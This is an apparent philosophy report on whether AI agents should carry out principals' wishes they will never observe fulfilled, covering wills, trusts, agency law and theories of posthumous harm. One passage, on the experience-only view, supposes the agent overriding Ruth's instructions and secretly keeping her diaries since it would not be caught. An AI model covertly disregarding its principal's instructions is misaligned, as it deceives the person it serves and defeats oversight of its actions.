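# Should AI agents honor preferences their principals will never observe being fulfilled?

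## The question and the ideas behind it

People often give instructions whose results they will never see. The most common example is a will, which is carried out after its author has died. Some donors give money and ask to hear nothing more about it. Other people leave instructions for a time when dementia may have made them forget giving them. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether fulfilling such a wish benefits the person who held it, and courts and legislatures have had to decide which of these wishes to enforce.

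The question now also arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and can act in the world for a person, their principal. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent to plan and book a two-week trip to Bora Bora, and who sees within the hour what it has arranged. That user can complain, cancel or change the instruction. The case is less clear when fulfilment is unobserved, meaning that the agent carries out a preference in a way its holder never experiences or learns of. Should an agent follow such instructions, for how long, and within what limits?

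Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, consider AI agents that run on a blockchain, a record shared among thousands of computers that no single party can switch off. Such an agent can hold its own funds and pay for its own computing, so it keeps running after its principal dies. The usual safeguards for AI agents, however, assume that the principal is still there to watch and correct them. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a person deliberately arranges for an agent to act after their death by signing an "agentic will", which an AI executor carries out once witnesses have verified the death. Both are works of speculative design, a method in which designers build an artefact from a possible future to find out what would go wrong with it. Part of the technology already exists: Spore.fun, which began in 2024, runs language-model agents that hold their own wallets and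 launch digital tokens to pay their running costs.

### Five instructions

Suppose that a woman called Ruth owns a house and some land, and that an AI agent manages her affairs. She leaves it five instructions:

- Delete my diaries without reading them.
- Pay my niece's school fees.
- Keep the footpath across my land open to the public for ever.
- Keep my house boarded up and empty.
- Send money every month to a town a long way from here, starting now, and never report back to me about it.

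The payments to the town begin while Ruth is alive. The rest takes effect when she dies.

These wishes are fairly ordinary, except perhaps the one about the house, but they affect other people very differently. The niece is a living child who may be counting on the fees. The footpath benefits walkers but places some burden on whoever owns the land after Ruth, with no end date. Nobody obviously gains from the loss of the diaries, and her family might have liked to read them. Keeping the house empty benefits no one and prevents somebody from living there. People in the town receive money from a donor who has chosen never to find out whether it helped.

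### Why she will never know

Death is the most obvious reason a principal might never see a preference fulfilled. Once Ruth has died, she cannot see what the agent does, change her mind, or explain what she meant. If her niece leaves school at sixteen to train as an electrician, the agent cannot ask Ruth whether "school fees" covers the course.

Lost capacity is different because the person is still alive. Ruth might develop severe dementia and live for ten more years, unable to remember the town or follow a report about it. She could still feel pleasure and distress, and she could form new wishes that clash with her old ones. For example, she might ask someone to read the diaries aloud to her.

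A principal may also be alive and competent but never be told whether a preference was fulfilled. Ruth is in this position with the town for as long as she keeps her faculties. She could cancel the payments tomorrow, or drop her own rule and ask for a report. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) gives the standard examples. In one, Parfit meets a stranger who has a disease that everyone believes to be fatal, and he strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit knowing. In another, Parfit is an exile who tried to give his children a good start in life and can never learn how they turned out. Their lives go badly, partly because of mistakes he made as a parent.

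Philosophers disagree about how far these situations differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), Aristotle reported a popular belief that a dead man can have good and ill fortune, just as a living man can who is unaware of what is happening. Parfit supported this belief by arguing that if the exile's failure as a parent is bad for him even though he never hears of it, it is hard to see why his dying in the meantime should matter, since his death only guarantees that he never will. The obvious reply is that while the exile is alive, he is someone for whom things can go badly. After his death there may be no such person, a difficulty that *Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood, 2026) calls the Problem of the Missing Subject. This problem does not arise when the principal is alive and merely uninformed, so an argument that covers Ruth's payments to the town may not cover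 her footpath. Lost capacity fits neither case well, because the subject is present but may no longer hold the wish.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who asks whether the agent "should" do as Ruth said may have any of four things in mind.

The question about benefit is whether carrying out the instruction makes Ruth's own life go better. Philosophers use "well-being" for how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* separates this from moral value with an example close to Ruth's. A gift to a development charity may be morally good and may help the people it reaches, but that leaves open whether making the gift was good for the giver. Philosophers call benefit or harm from events after a person's death posthumous, and Heathwood presumes that if one is possible, so is the other. Both differ from the harm of dying.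 One can consistently hold that death was bad for Ruth because it deprived her of some good years, and that nothing after it could be bad for her.

A separate question is whether the agent, or the people who control it, would wrong Ruth by ignoring her. It is easy to treat wronging and harming as one idea, because harming people is the most familiar way to wrong them and, on some moral theories, the only way. Heathwood distinguishes the two with the case of Zed, who has made clear that he wants cremation but whose survivors bury him. They seem to wrong him, perhaps by harming him. But they may also have broken a promise, violated a right of his, or dealt with his property without his consent, and any of these could explain the wrong without assuming that Zed is worse off. Philosophers disagree about whether the dead can be harmed or wronged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,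 Ernest Partridge thought that people can wrong the dead but cannot harm them, J. S. Taylor argues that they can do neither, and Thomas Nagel held that breaking a deathbed promise injures the dead man himself.

People other than Ruth can also have claims, called third-party claims. If the niece's parents chose an expensive school because Ruth had told them she would pay, the girl has a grievance when the money stops, whether or not anything can still be good or bad for Ruth. Third-party claims can also count against an instruction. If a sound house stands empty on a dead woman's orders, a family looking for somewhere to live has some complaint, though how strong it is remains a separate question.

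A final question is whether the law should enforce the instruction. Courts leave many real obligations unenforced, and they uphold some arrangements for reasons, such as certainty about who owns what, that have little to do with what anyone owes the dead. The philosopher Joel Feinberg observed in 1974, in a passage that Heathwood quotes, that the law seldom treats a dead man as having interests that defamation could injure. The law does, however, give effect to wills. A theory of what is good for people does not settle the legal question either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such a theory has no direct moral implications by itself, and someone with very definite views about the good life may still oppose all interference with how others live.

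The answer to one of these questions can be "yes" even if the answer to the rest is "no". The agent might have a duty to pay the school fees, but owe that duty only to the niece. Keeping the house shut might do Ruth some good, but the agent might still have no right to do it.

### Three theories of well-being

Whether something can benefit Ruth depends on what well-being is. Philosophers usually follow Parfit in dividing theories of well-being into three kinds.

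Hedonists such as Jeremy Bentham hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. This theory implies the experience requirement, the principle that an event can be good or bad for someone only if it affects their experience. No event after Ruth's death can then be good or bad for her, because she can no longer feel anything. Nor does she benefit when the money reaches the town without her knowledge. Any comfort she takes in having given the order does count, but she would take the same comfort if the agent secretly kept the money.

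On a desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes better when what they want happens and worse when it does not. A desire is satisfied when the wanted thing happens, whether or not the person feels satisfied. A desire for the rain to stop, for example, is satisfied if the rain stops, even if the person has fallen asleep. In its standard form, the theory therefore implies that events after Ruth's death can be good or bad for her if she had wishes about them.

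Many desire theorists find the standard form too broad. It implies that the stranger's cure made Parfit's life go better, which Parfit found so implausible that he rejected it. He discussed a narrower version, the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. The exile's wish to be a successful parent counts, but his bare wish for his children to flourish does not, so if an avalanche kills one of them, the theory does not treat the death as bad for him. Ruth's diaries are plainly part of her life. The distant town is harder to classify. The welfare of its people resembles the stranger's cure, but the gift is something she set out to do, and whether it succeeds may be a fact about her. Mark Overvold, another desire theorist whom Heathwood discusses, counted only desires for events that can occur only while the person exists, which excludes everything that happens after death.

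Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The good things might include knowledge, friendship and being a good parent, and the bad things might include being betrayed, deceived or slandered. The contents of the list determine what the theory implies about events after death. In a deliberately slight example from Heathwood, false belief is on the list of bad things, and the actor Christopher Walken dies believing that Quentin Tarantino will win an Oscar next year. If Tarantino loses, Walken's life will have contained one more bad thing than if Tarantino had won. A theorist who lists betrayal could reason the same way about someone who opens Ruth's diaries after promising to destroy them.

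Philosophers have reached no consensus on which theory is right. Heathwood notes that, partly for this reason, writers on posthumous harm rarely choose a theory first and then deduce the answer. One can also argue from a view about posthumous harm to a theory. Someone who finds posthumous harm absurd may count that in favour of hedonism, and Overvold narrowed his theory because he could not see how events after a person's death could serve that person's interests.

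### Why the puzzle assumes no afterlife

Philosophers writing on these questions generally assume that there is no afterlife, and this report does too. Without that assumption, the dead pose no special difficulty. If Ruth were still conscious after her death and learned that someone had sold her house, the news could distress her as it would a living person, and even a hedonist could agree that the sale was bad for her. Heathwood makes the stronger assumption that people stop existing at the moment of death. This sets aside the view that a person normally goes on existing for a while as a corpse, and it makes the problem hardest, because there is no subject left for the later event to affect.

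Many real principals will not share the assumption. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* raises the question of what a Buddhist, a Christian, a Hindu, a Muslim and an atheist would each want an AI agent to carry on after their deaths. The assumption isolates one problem, and an agent acting for a religious principal does not need to believe it.

### Wills, trusts and agency

The law already has several arrangements for one person to act on another's wishes, and Ruth's instructions do not all fall under the same one.

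A will is a document that directs what happens to a person's property after death. The testator makes the will, and the executor carries it out. According to *Making a will*, a guide from the British government, the testator must be at least 18, be of sound mind and act voluntarily. The will must be in writing, and the testator must sign it in front of two adult witnesses, who then sign it too. Instructions that Ruth typed to her AI agent would not meet these requirements. While she is of sound mind, she can replace her will or add a signed and witnessed amendment, called a codicil, as often as she likes.

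In a trust, one person (the trustee) manages property for the benefit of another (the beneficiary). The settlor provides the property, and the trustee becomes its legal owner but must deal with it as the settlor's document directs. A trust can begin during the settlor's life or under a will, and it can outlast any particular trustee, so it suits a task that takes years. The school fees fit this pattern easily, with the niece as beneficiary, but the boarded-up house does not because it has no beneficiary.

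An agent, such as an estate agent or a lawyer, acts for another person, the principal, with that person's authority. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, meaning that the agent owes the principal loyalty. The relationship arises when the principal agrees to have the agent act for them and under their control, and the agent consents. If Ruth asked a human assistant to send the monthly payments, they would have this relationship. An agent's authority ordinarily ends when the principal dies.

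Ruth's AI agent is an "agent" in the computer scientist's sense, but that doesn't make it one in the lawyer's sense. Desai and Riedl argue that AI agents are fundamentally software, and that applying agency law to them directly is a poor way to understand or control them. They propose that engineers instead use that law as a specification that lists harms to design against and goals their systems should meet. They find that computer science has so far left out the law's duty of loyalty and its rules on conflicts of interest.

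## The case that only experienced fulfilment matters

Wills, trusts and agency law determine who may act for Ruth, but not whether doing as she wished benefits her. According to one very old view, it benefits her only if she experiences it. The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) gave the classic argument for this view, and several philosophers now defend versions that assume less than his.

### Epicurus's argument

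Epicurus was writing about death itself, not about what happens afterwards. In his *Letter to Menoeceus* he claimed that "everything good and bad lies in sensation" and that "when death is present, then we are not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his reasoning in roughly these steps:

1. Only pleasant experiences are good for a person in themselves, and only painful ones are bad in themselves.
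2. Being dead is not an experience, so it is not bad in itself.
3. Anything else is bad for a person only if it causes them to have something that is bad in itself.
4. Being dead causes no experiences at all.
5. Being dead is therefore not bad for the person who has died.

Dying can still hurt, and nothing in the argument denies that.

Step 3 is probably the easiest to attack. Thomas Nagel noted that something can also be bad for us by keeping good things from us. If an anaesthetic makes a man sleep through a happy occasion, he has lost something, though he feels no pain. Death may be bad in the same way when it deprives a person of years they would have enjoyed.

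Nagel's point does not support the view that later events can harm the dead. If the agent sells Ruth's house a year after her funeral, the sale costs her no pleasure, because she had none still to come. Epicurus's argument is therefore stronger when applied to later events than when applied to death. Christopher Belshaw, in *Posthumous harms*, is surprised that so many philosophers expect the same answer about death and about later events.

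### Two separate requirements

Modern versions of the argument don't need all of Epicurus's hedonism. They rely on the experience requirement, the existence requirement or both.

Under the experience requirement, an event is good or bad for someone only if it affects their experience. Heathwood takes this to mean that the person's experience would have been different if the event had not happened. Shelly Kagan expressed the idea's appeal by asking how something could really benefit a person "if it never 'touches' her".

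Under the existence requirement, something can be intrinsically bad for someone at a time only if they exist at that time. The word "intrinsically" is needed because an event can cause harm to someone who does not exist yet. In Heathwood's example, a company dumps toxic waste near where Jules will be born two years later. The dumping may well harm Jules, but whatever is bad for him in itself, such as an illness, has to happen while he exists.

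This second requirement gives the Problem of the Missing Subject its force, because it rules out harm when there is nobody to suffer it. Ott (2012), in *Are There Duties To The Dead?*, makes the point through grammar. In Ott's example, Mrs White gave much of her working life to a small laundromat, and after her death her son Jimmy wonders whether selling it would harm her. "To harm" is a transitive verb, so it needs an object. Ott presumes that the corpse is not that object, and Mrs White no longer exists.

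Ruth's payments to the distant town show that the two requirements are independent. While she is alive and uninformed, only the experience requirement implies that the payments can't benefit her. A philosopher could therefore reject the experience requirement, accept that the payments benefit Ruth during her life, and still deny that anything the agent does after her death can benefit her. So showing that what we don't know can hurt us is not enough to establish posthumous harm. Most defenders of posthumous harm use the one gap the existence requirement leaves, arguing that the harm falls earlier, while the person was alive.

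### Partridge, Callahan and others

"Nothing happens to the dead," Ernest Partridge wrote in 1981, in a passage that Geoffrey Scarre quotes in *The interests of the dead*. Partridge argued that no later event can change any moment of a completed life, so phrases such as "harm to the dead" refer to no one who can be harmed. In *Progressive Chapter 14*, on his website The Online Gadfly, he calls this conclusion a "discomforting outcome", and he went on to defend respect for the dead on other grounds.

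In 1987, Joan Callahan argued against the idea that posthumous harm occurs while the person is alive. Suppose a negligent mortician buries Zed, who wanted cremation. If the burial harmed Zed while he was alive, the mortician would seem to have been blameworthy then, before he had done anything wrong. Raymond Belliotti answered that blame can begin with the act even if the harm came earlier. That seems right, so Callahan's better argument is the missing-subject problem, that a dead person no longer exists to be harmed.

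James Stacey Taylor argues from hedonism and accepts all of Epicurus's conclusions, including that death does not harm the person who dies. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) treats the experience requirement as the right motivation for hedonism. Bramble also counts the oddity of posthumous harm in hedonism's favour, and Partridge used the same oddity to support the experience requirement. Someone who thinks Ruth's wishes still matter to how her life went will not accept that requirement.

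L. W. Sumner, who also defends the experience requirement, has a historical explanation for the popularity of the rival view, desire-satisfaction theory. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* (Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, 2024) recounts his explanation that policymakers cared about happiness but considered it impossible to measure, so economists counted preferences instead, because choices reveal them. Over the twentieth century, on Sumner's account, people forgot that preferences had been a stand-in. If he is right, this explains why desire-satisfaction theory can seem obvious, but the theory could still be true, because a measure that economists adopted for convenience might turn out to be what matters.

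Belshaw reaches a similar conclusion with a theory of harm that does not mention pleasure. On his account, an event harms someone only if it causes a bad change in the person or prevents a good one, and a change in their relations to other things is not enough. A woman asleep on another continent becomes an aunt when her sister gives birth, but her own condition does not change. When the agent ignores Ruth's instructions, she becomes someone whose wishes went unmet, which is the same kind of change. The notion of harm, Belshaw writes, "seems to point to some description of your internal condition", and the dead have none. Death can still harm a person because it changes their internal condition, but undiscovered slander harms nobody, dead or alive, except in contrived cases.

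To support this, Belshaw imagines someone who spends years on a book that comes out after their death. The book might flop or do very well, but "either way, your experience is the same". Scarre (2013) replies in *The vulnerability of the dead* that this begs the question. The criticism is fair, because both sides agree that the author's experience is the same and disagree about whether anything else counts.

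One of Scarre's own examples gives the view better support. Vin Gough, a painter, craves critical acclaim but meets only scorn, and he dies poor and convinced that he has failed. A few years later, the critics decide that he was a genius. It sounds strained to claim that his miserable life went better than he thought. Scarre pairs him with a version of King Priam of Troy who dies content while the Greek fleet is still at sea and nobody suspects that it is coming. Many people feel that the fall of Troy is bad for this Priam too. Scarre accepts both reactions because he thinks that well-being includes both how a life feels and whether its projects last. Someone who holds the experience requirement has to explain the second reaction away, perhaps by saying that readers find it hard to set aside their knowledge of what is coming.

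### The deceived businessman and the experience machine

The best-known counterexample to the experience requirement is Nagel's case of a living man whose friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him, but treat him politely to his face. He never finds out, and it never affects how he feels. Kagan developed this into the case of the deceived businessman. Most philosophers who discuss the businessman think that something is going badly for him, but the experience requirement implies that nothing is.

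A hedonist can accept this implication. The friends are behaving badly, and we can criticise them without supposing that the man is worse off. The case is also hard to imagine as described, because people who despise someone usually let it show in the end, and our alarm on his behalf may be a reaction to that risk. Alternatively, a hedonist can revise the theory. Fred Feldman proposed a version in which a pleasure is worth more or less depending on whether what the person takes pleasure in is true, so the businessman's pleasure in his friendships loses value. But as Heathwood points out, this version also allows a kind of posthumous harm, because later events can determine whether someone took pleasure in a truth.

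Robert Nozick's 1974 experience machine raises the same problem on a larger scale. Nozick imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. He expected nearly everyone to refuse to plug in, and many philosophers took this as a decisive objection to hedonism.

Hedonists reply that people refuse the machine for bad reasons, such as doubt that it would work, guilt about leaving their families, or horror at the tank. People may also have a status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard tested for this bias by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) reports that 87 per cent preferred the machine when real life meant a maximum-security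 prison, and 50 per cent did when it meant being a millionaire in Monaco. The second result is surprising if people care deeply about contact with reality.

De Brigard's groups were small, with 24 students in the prison version. Basil Smith, who criticised the samples, tried a comparable scenario on a more varied group in two countries, and 71 per cent chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59 per cent of De Brigard's students. But Smith does not think the preference is irrational. Dan Weijers reports in *Experience machine experiments* that Smith suggests people want to keep the relationships they have, and that this may be sensible. De Brigard has not changed his mind, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he adds risk aversion to the list of distorting factors.

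In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to write a fairer version of Nozick's thought experiment. He gave Nozick's version to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them preferred reality. His own version described a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. Of about 80 students, 54.5 per cent thought that Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life. An earlier experiment had isolated the effect of the status quo. Just over 60 per cent of 124 students chose the machine for Boris when he had already lived in both the machine and reality, compared with about 48 per cent of 93 when the machine would be new to him. Status quo bias may therefore be real, but an effect of that size cannot explain most of the difference between responses to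 Nozick's version and the fairer one. Weijers concluded that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

Rowland pointed out that Boris's life in the machine is much more enjoyable in the fairer test, so someone who values both pleasure and reality could still choose the machine for him. Rowland rewrote the story to make the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people recruited online then said that Boris should choose the real one. If nothing but experience mattered, the choice would make no difference, yet only one of the 73 took that view. Some participants may not have fully believed that the machine would never fail, but this is still the best evidence in these surveys that most people reject the experience requirement. The result doesn't test the existence requirement, because Boris exists in both of his possible lives.

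### What people think about well-being and the dead

When a survey asks about lives that differ in how pleasant they are, people's answers depend mostly on feelings. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, gave ordinary people a version of Nagel's case in which a man is cheerful and satisfied only because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated his life before and after learning of the deception. How he felt affected the ratings far more than his real circumstances did, although his circumstances had more influence on whether he was judged to have a "good life" than on whether he was judged "happy".

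Bronsteen and colleagues compared all three kinds of theory. In their first study, 1,253 people each read about a man called Richard and rated how well his life went for him, from 1 to 7. The researchers varied his happiness, his achievements, or whether he had the career he wanted. All three affected the ratings, but happiness had the largest effect. Richard scored 6.7 when he was happy and 3.9 when he was sad, while getting the career he wanted raised his score only from 5.6 to 6.5. A second study, of 1,128 people, used cases where the theories disagree. In one version of a story, Jenny was a cheerful small-town ballet teacher who had always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris, and in another she was famous but miserable. Across this and similar stories, happy people without what they wanted averaged 5.6, and unhappy people who had it averaged 3.7.

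These results partly support hedonism. The participants did not think that only happiness counts, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not exactly match the happy characters' level of happiness to the satisfied characters' level of satisfaction. Philosophers are less sympathetic to hedonism. In a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers that Bronsteen and colleagues cite, 13 per cent accepted hedonism, 53 per cent accepted an objective list theory, and 77 per cent said they would not enter Nozick's machine. Defenders of Nozick's argument can claim that trained judgement should count for more, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses as the expertise objection.

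Far fewer studies concern the dead. In *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, Rozin and Stellar (2009) had 68 American students read 18 short life stories and rate each from 0 to 100. In one, Alex discovers a drug that cures a painful disease, and the world praises him until he dies at 75. The students gave this life an average of 86 for goodness. In another version, people find out after his death that the drug causes serious birth defects and has done more harm than good, and the average fell to 58. The average for a political prisoner called Jose rose from 25 to 46 when his country made him a hero after his death. How religious the students were made no significant difference, though the researchers did not ask whether they believed in an afterlife.

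This is weaker evidence against the view that only experience matters than it first appears, because the students' ratings of how much happiness each life contained also changed. Alex's fell from 85 to 72, although nothing that happened after his death could have made him less happy at 50. Rozin and Stellar suggest that the ending may have affected how students saw the rest of the life, or that students could not set aside what they knew and Alex did not. The happiness ratings moved about half as far as the goodness ratings, so the same distortion might explain about half of the change in goodness. The wording of the goodness question, "For you personally, how good is this life?", is another problem, because someone could mark Alex down for the injured babies without thinking that *he* was any worse off.

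Asking people directly may not work any better. Heathwood's impression is that most people are inclined to say no when asked whether events after their death could benefit or harm them. Weijers has found that non-philosophers answer general questions about unexperienced events confidently, then often contradict themselves when he asks about an insult behind someone's back. Surveys can test a philosopher's claim that "everyone" finds something obvious, but they can't settle whether anything can benefit the dead, and a consistent hedonist would not change her mind even if every respondent disagreed with her.

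### What the view implies for Ruth's agent

If only experienced fulfilment matters, the agent's reasons for following instructions after Ruth's death have to come from people who are still alive.

The school fees are an easy case. The agent should pay them because the niece is alive and will notice if the money stops. If she leaves school at sixteen to train as an electrician, the agent should use the money in whatever way helps her most, and Ruth's opinion matters only as evidence of what would help.

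The people in the distant town also benefit, so the agent has a reason to keep sending money. That reason would be equally strong if the donor had been a stranger, and it would favour a different town that needed the money more. Ruth might also ask for a report after all, and learning that the agent had stopped paying would upset her. This gives the agent another reason to do as she said, but only while she is alive.

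The agent should weigh the walkers' enjoyment of the footpath against the burden on whoever owns the land. Ruth's wish to keep the path open "for ever" doesn't count in itself, so if people stop using it, the agent can let it close.

Deleting the diaries is harder to justify. The agent would have a reason to delete them if they contained something that would hurt a living person. Otherwise, it should keep them if Ruth's family would enjoy reading them. If Ruth develops dementia and asks someone to read them aloud, her pleasure in listening counts too, because she would experience it.

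Another, more general reason to follow the instructions of the dead is that many living people take comfort in expecting others to respect their wishes after they die, and they would lose some of that comfort if they learned that AI agents ignored such wishes. But this is mainly a reason to avoid being caught, so it hardly applies to an agent that could secretly keep a copy of the diaries.

For the boarded-up house, that general worry is the only reason to obey. A family who needed somewhere to live would notice the difference every day, so the agent should let them move in unless the worry is very serious.

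## The case that unobserved fulfilment benefits the principal

If only experiences can be good or bad for Ruth, her agent has no reason to obey her for her own sake after she dies. Philosophers who think the agent does have such a reason usually appeal to what she wanted.

### Harm as a frustrated desire

Heathwood calls the standard version of this view the Desire-Frustration Account of Posthumous Harm. On this account, a state of affairs harms someone posthumously when, and because, it meets two conditions:

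1. It obtains after the person is dead.
2. It frustrates one of that person's desires.

Zed wanted to be cremated, but his survivors bury him, which frustrates his desire. If having a frustrated desire is bad in itself for a person, the burial is bad for Zed. It also happens after his death, so it meets both conditions. By the same reasoning, cremating him would have benefited him.

Someone can accept this account without accepting that desires are all that matters to well-being. Frustrated desires only have to be one of the things that are bad for people, so an objective list theorist who includes them can agree. The word "harm" also matters little. Fred Feldman suspected that nothing can harm a person who no longer exists, but he thought something might still be *bad for* that person. That would be reason enough for Ruth's agent to hesitate before ignoring her.

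Some desires seem so silly or nasty that frustrating them wouldn't be bad for anyone. Heathwood mentions a person who wants to spend their life counting blades of grass and another who wants to set a cat on fire for fun. David Papineau's solution is to count only desires for things worth wanting. Most wishes about what happens after death, including Zed's, would still count. Ruth's wish to keep a sound house boarded up might not, though this could depend on her reasons, which she has not given the agent.

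### Other places and other times

A wish might still matter after its holder has died, and a comparison with space helps show why. Suppose Ruth wants her niece to be safe at a school fifty miles away. If the niece is safe, Ruth has what she wants, even though she is at home. Anyone who thinks a preference can be fulfilled only during its holder's lifetime has to explain why distance in time matters when distance in space does not.

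If Ruth cared only about the news that reaches her from the school, and not about the school itself, she should be indifferent to someone attacking her niece there, provided that she would never hear about it. Few people care about their families in that way. Also, if only events during Ruth's existence can count, it matters a great deal when she stops existing, and that may be very unclear after ten years of severe dementia.

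*Value after death* (Frugé, 2022) includes an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A man is on holiday on a remote island. On Friday his life's work collapses at home, but the news cannot reach the island until Monday, and a shark kills him on Sunday. McMahan found it hard to believe that the man's misfortune would be any different if the collapse had come shortly after his death.

These comparisons work better against the experience requirement than against the existence requirement. While the niece is at school, Ruth is alive somewhere, so there is a person for whom things can go well or badly. Eternalists, who hold that past people are as real as present ones, would reply that Ruth's being in the past is rather like her being in another town. In *The vulnerability of the dead*, Scarre doubts that this provides the right kind of subject. Sailors ate the last dodos on Mauritius about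 three centuries ago, which may have been bad for those dodos, but no dodos are suffering now. A defender of posthumous benefit still has to explain who is better off, and when.

### Who is worse off, and when?

In 1984 George Pitcher gave what has become the usual answer, that the victim is the living person who held the desire. Hauskeller (2017), in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, sets out Pitcher's main example. The philosopher Bishop Berkeley had a son, William, who died at 14. Suppose a genetic condition had made this early death inevitable. Throughout William's childhood, Berkeley would have had a son who was going to die young, which Pitcher considered a misfortune for Berkeley whether or not he knew. If Berkeley had died first, he would still have been the father of such a boy in his last years, so the misfortune would still have fallen within his life.

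Scarre thinks many critics misread this position. They insist on the existence requirement, but Pitcher accepted it and claimed only that the *event* responsible for the harm can come after death.

Joel Feinberg reached the same view after first trying another. In *Harm and Self-Interest* (1977), he wrote that people suffer harm in the usual legal sense only when a human being invades one of their interests. An earthquake that destroyed Ruth's footpath would not harm her in this sense, but an agent that sold the land might. He suggested that the true subjects of harm are the interests, which can outlast the person. By 1984 he had given up this idea because it sounded "as if each interest were a little person in its own right". He now held that someone whose cause will fail after their death is worse off from the moment they invest enough in it to make it one of their interests.

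Other philosophers have looked for something that survives death and can be the victim. Daniel Sperling proposed a "Human Subject" that always exists, though not physically. In *Permanent Value* (2022), Frugé suggested that people continue after death as abstract objects. Raymond Belliotti appealed to a person's biography, which can gain events after the person dies, but he concluded that a burial could make Zed's *life* worse without harming Zed.

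Heathwood asks how Zed could turn into an abstract object, and how something without consciousness could fare well or badly. Partly because of such questions, Frugé now leans towards the simpler view, which Harriet Baber also holds, that things can be good or bad for people after their deaths even if nothing of them remains, as long as they were once alive. Accepting this view means giving up the existence requirement.

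Frugé supports this view with an extended version of McMahan's story. Aggie, an agricultural entrepreneur, is scuba diving off a remote island while her life's work falls apart at home. On Friday she loses the funding for her water systems, and over the weekend the contracts for her farm buildings fall through. A shark kills her on Sunday. On Monday the regulator permanently bans her genetically modified tomato, and bans on her other products follow. Aggie hears about none of it. Frugé thinks it would be arbitrary to hold that Friday's losses harm her but Monday's do not, or that Monday's losses harm her only on the days before Monday.

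The example suggests that Monday's losses matter as much as Friday's, but it doesn't establish that they matter *on Monday*. Pitcher could treat all the losses alike by holding that each one made Aggie worse off during the years she wanted her business to succeed.

Frugé also argues that death could not remain bad for people unless their well-being lasted beyond it. Suppose a woman dies at eighty but would otherwise have had twenty more good years. If lives lose all their value for us when we die, then once those twenty years have passed, the longer life and the shorter one are both worth nothing to her. Frugé compares them to two cups whose water has evaporated. But one cup did hold more water than the other, and that remains true when both are dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar answer, on which "her death was bad for her" compares two whole lives and is timelessly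 true. If that is right, her death can remain bad for her even if her well-being doesn't last beyond it.

One could also deny that the harm has a date. Thomas Nagel suggested that a person has a definite place in time but that the good and ill that befall them may not. Some bad things do have dates, however, since a headache is plainly bad for someone while it hurts. Some unfelt harms seem to have dates too, since the natural view is that mocking a living man behind his back harms him when it happens. A defender could say that only harms from events after death lack a date, but Heathwood finds this "dubiously ad hoc".

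### The last cigarette

Critics of posthumous harm can combine the objections about timing into a dilemma:

1. If the burial harms Zed, it harms him either after his death or before it.
2. It cannot harm him after his death, because he does not exist then.
3. It cannot harm him before his death, because a later event would then have to cause an earlier one.
4. So the burial does not harm Zed.

Baber and Frugé reject step 2, and someone who thinks that the harm has no date rejects step 1. Most defenders follow Pitcher in rejecting step 3, often with an example about smoking. In Heathwood's version, Mia lights a cigarette and announces that it is her last. Five years later she smokes another. Her lapse makes it true that the earlier cigarette was not her last, but it doesn't physically affect that cigarette or anything else in the past. Similarly, burying Zed makes it true that his desire for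 cremation would go unfulfilled.

James Stacey Taylor accepts that such cases are innocent but thinks defenders still have to show that *harm* can work like this. Heathwood answers that the burial makes Zed's earlier desire a frustrated one, which is no more mysterious than what happened to Mia's cigarette. He adds that people are worse off at any time when they have a frustrated desire. It follows that Zed was worse off while he was alive, and neither claim requires a cause to work backwards.

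Hauskeller objects that this would fix the future in advance. He argues that if it were already true in 2017 that Barack Obama had been the penultimate American president, nobody could ever succeed Donald Trump. Ott similarly thinks that Pitcher and Feinberg are committed to determinism. Hauskeller and Ott both seem to confuse what *will* happen with what *must* happen. Mia could have resisted that later cigarette, and if she had, her announcement would have been true. Some philosophers think that claims about an open future are neither true nor false until the time comes. They can hold that Zed's desire becomes frustrated only when the burial takes place. Heathwood allows that this position may have serious problems, but it does not involve backward causation.

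The cigarette reply therefore defeats the charge of backward causation, but it does not support Heathwood's added principle, which a critic can still reject. David Velleman rejects it because he thinks that how well off someone is now is a fact about the present, not about its relation to the future.

Ott makes a similar point with identical twins who are equally healthy at birth in 1960. A gardening accident will paralyse one of them in 2015. Ott thinks that Pitcher must count this twin as worse off than her sister from birth. Pitcher can avoid this for the newborn, who has no desires yet about walking in middle age. But if at ten she wants to be able to walk all her life, Pitcher has to accept the strange conclusion that she is already worse off than her equally healthy and cheerful sister because of an accident 45 years away.

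The strangeness comes from dating the harm to the time of the desire. The alternative is to date it to the time of the object, when the wanted thing happens or fails to happen. This makes better sense of the twins, because the accident then harms the woman in 2015. But it has odd results when the desire comes after the object. Heathwood imagines Fabienne, a new baseball fan who learns that the Los Angeles Dodgers played in the 2018 World Series and wants them to have won. They lost, so on this view their defeat was bad for Fabienne in 2018, before she cared about them.

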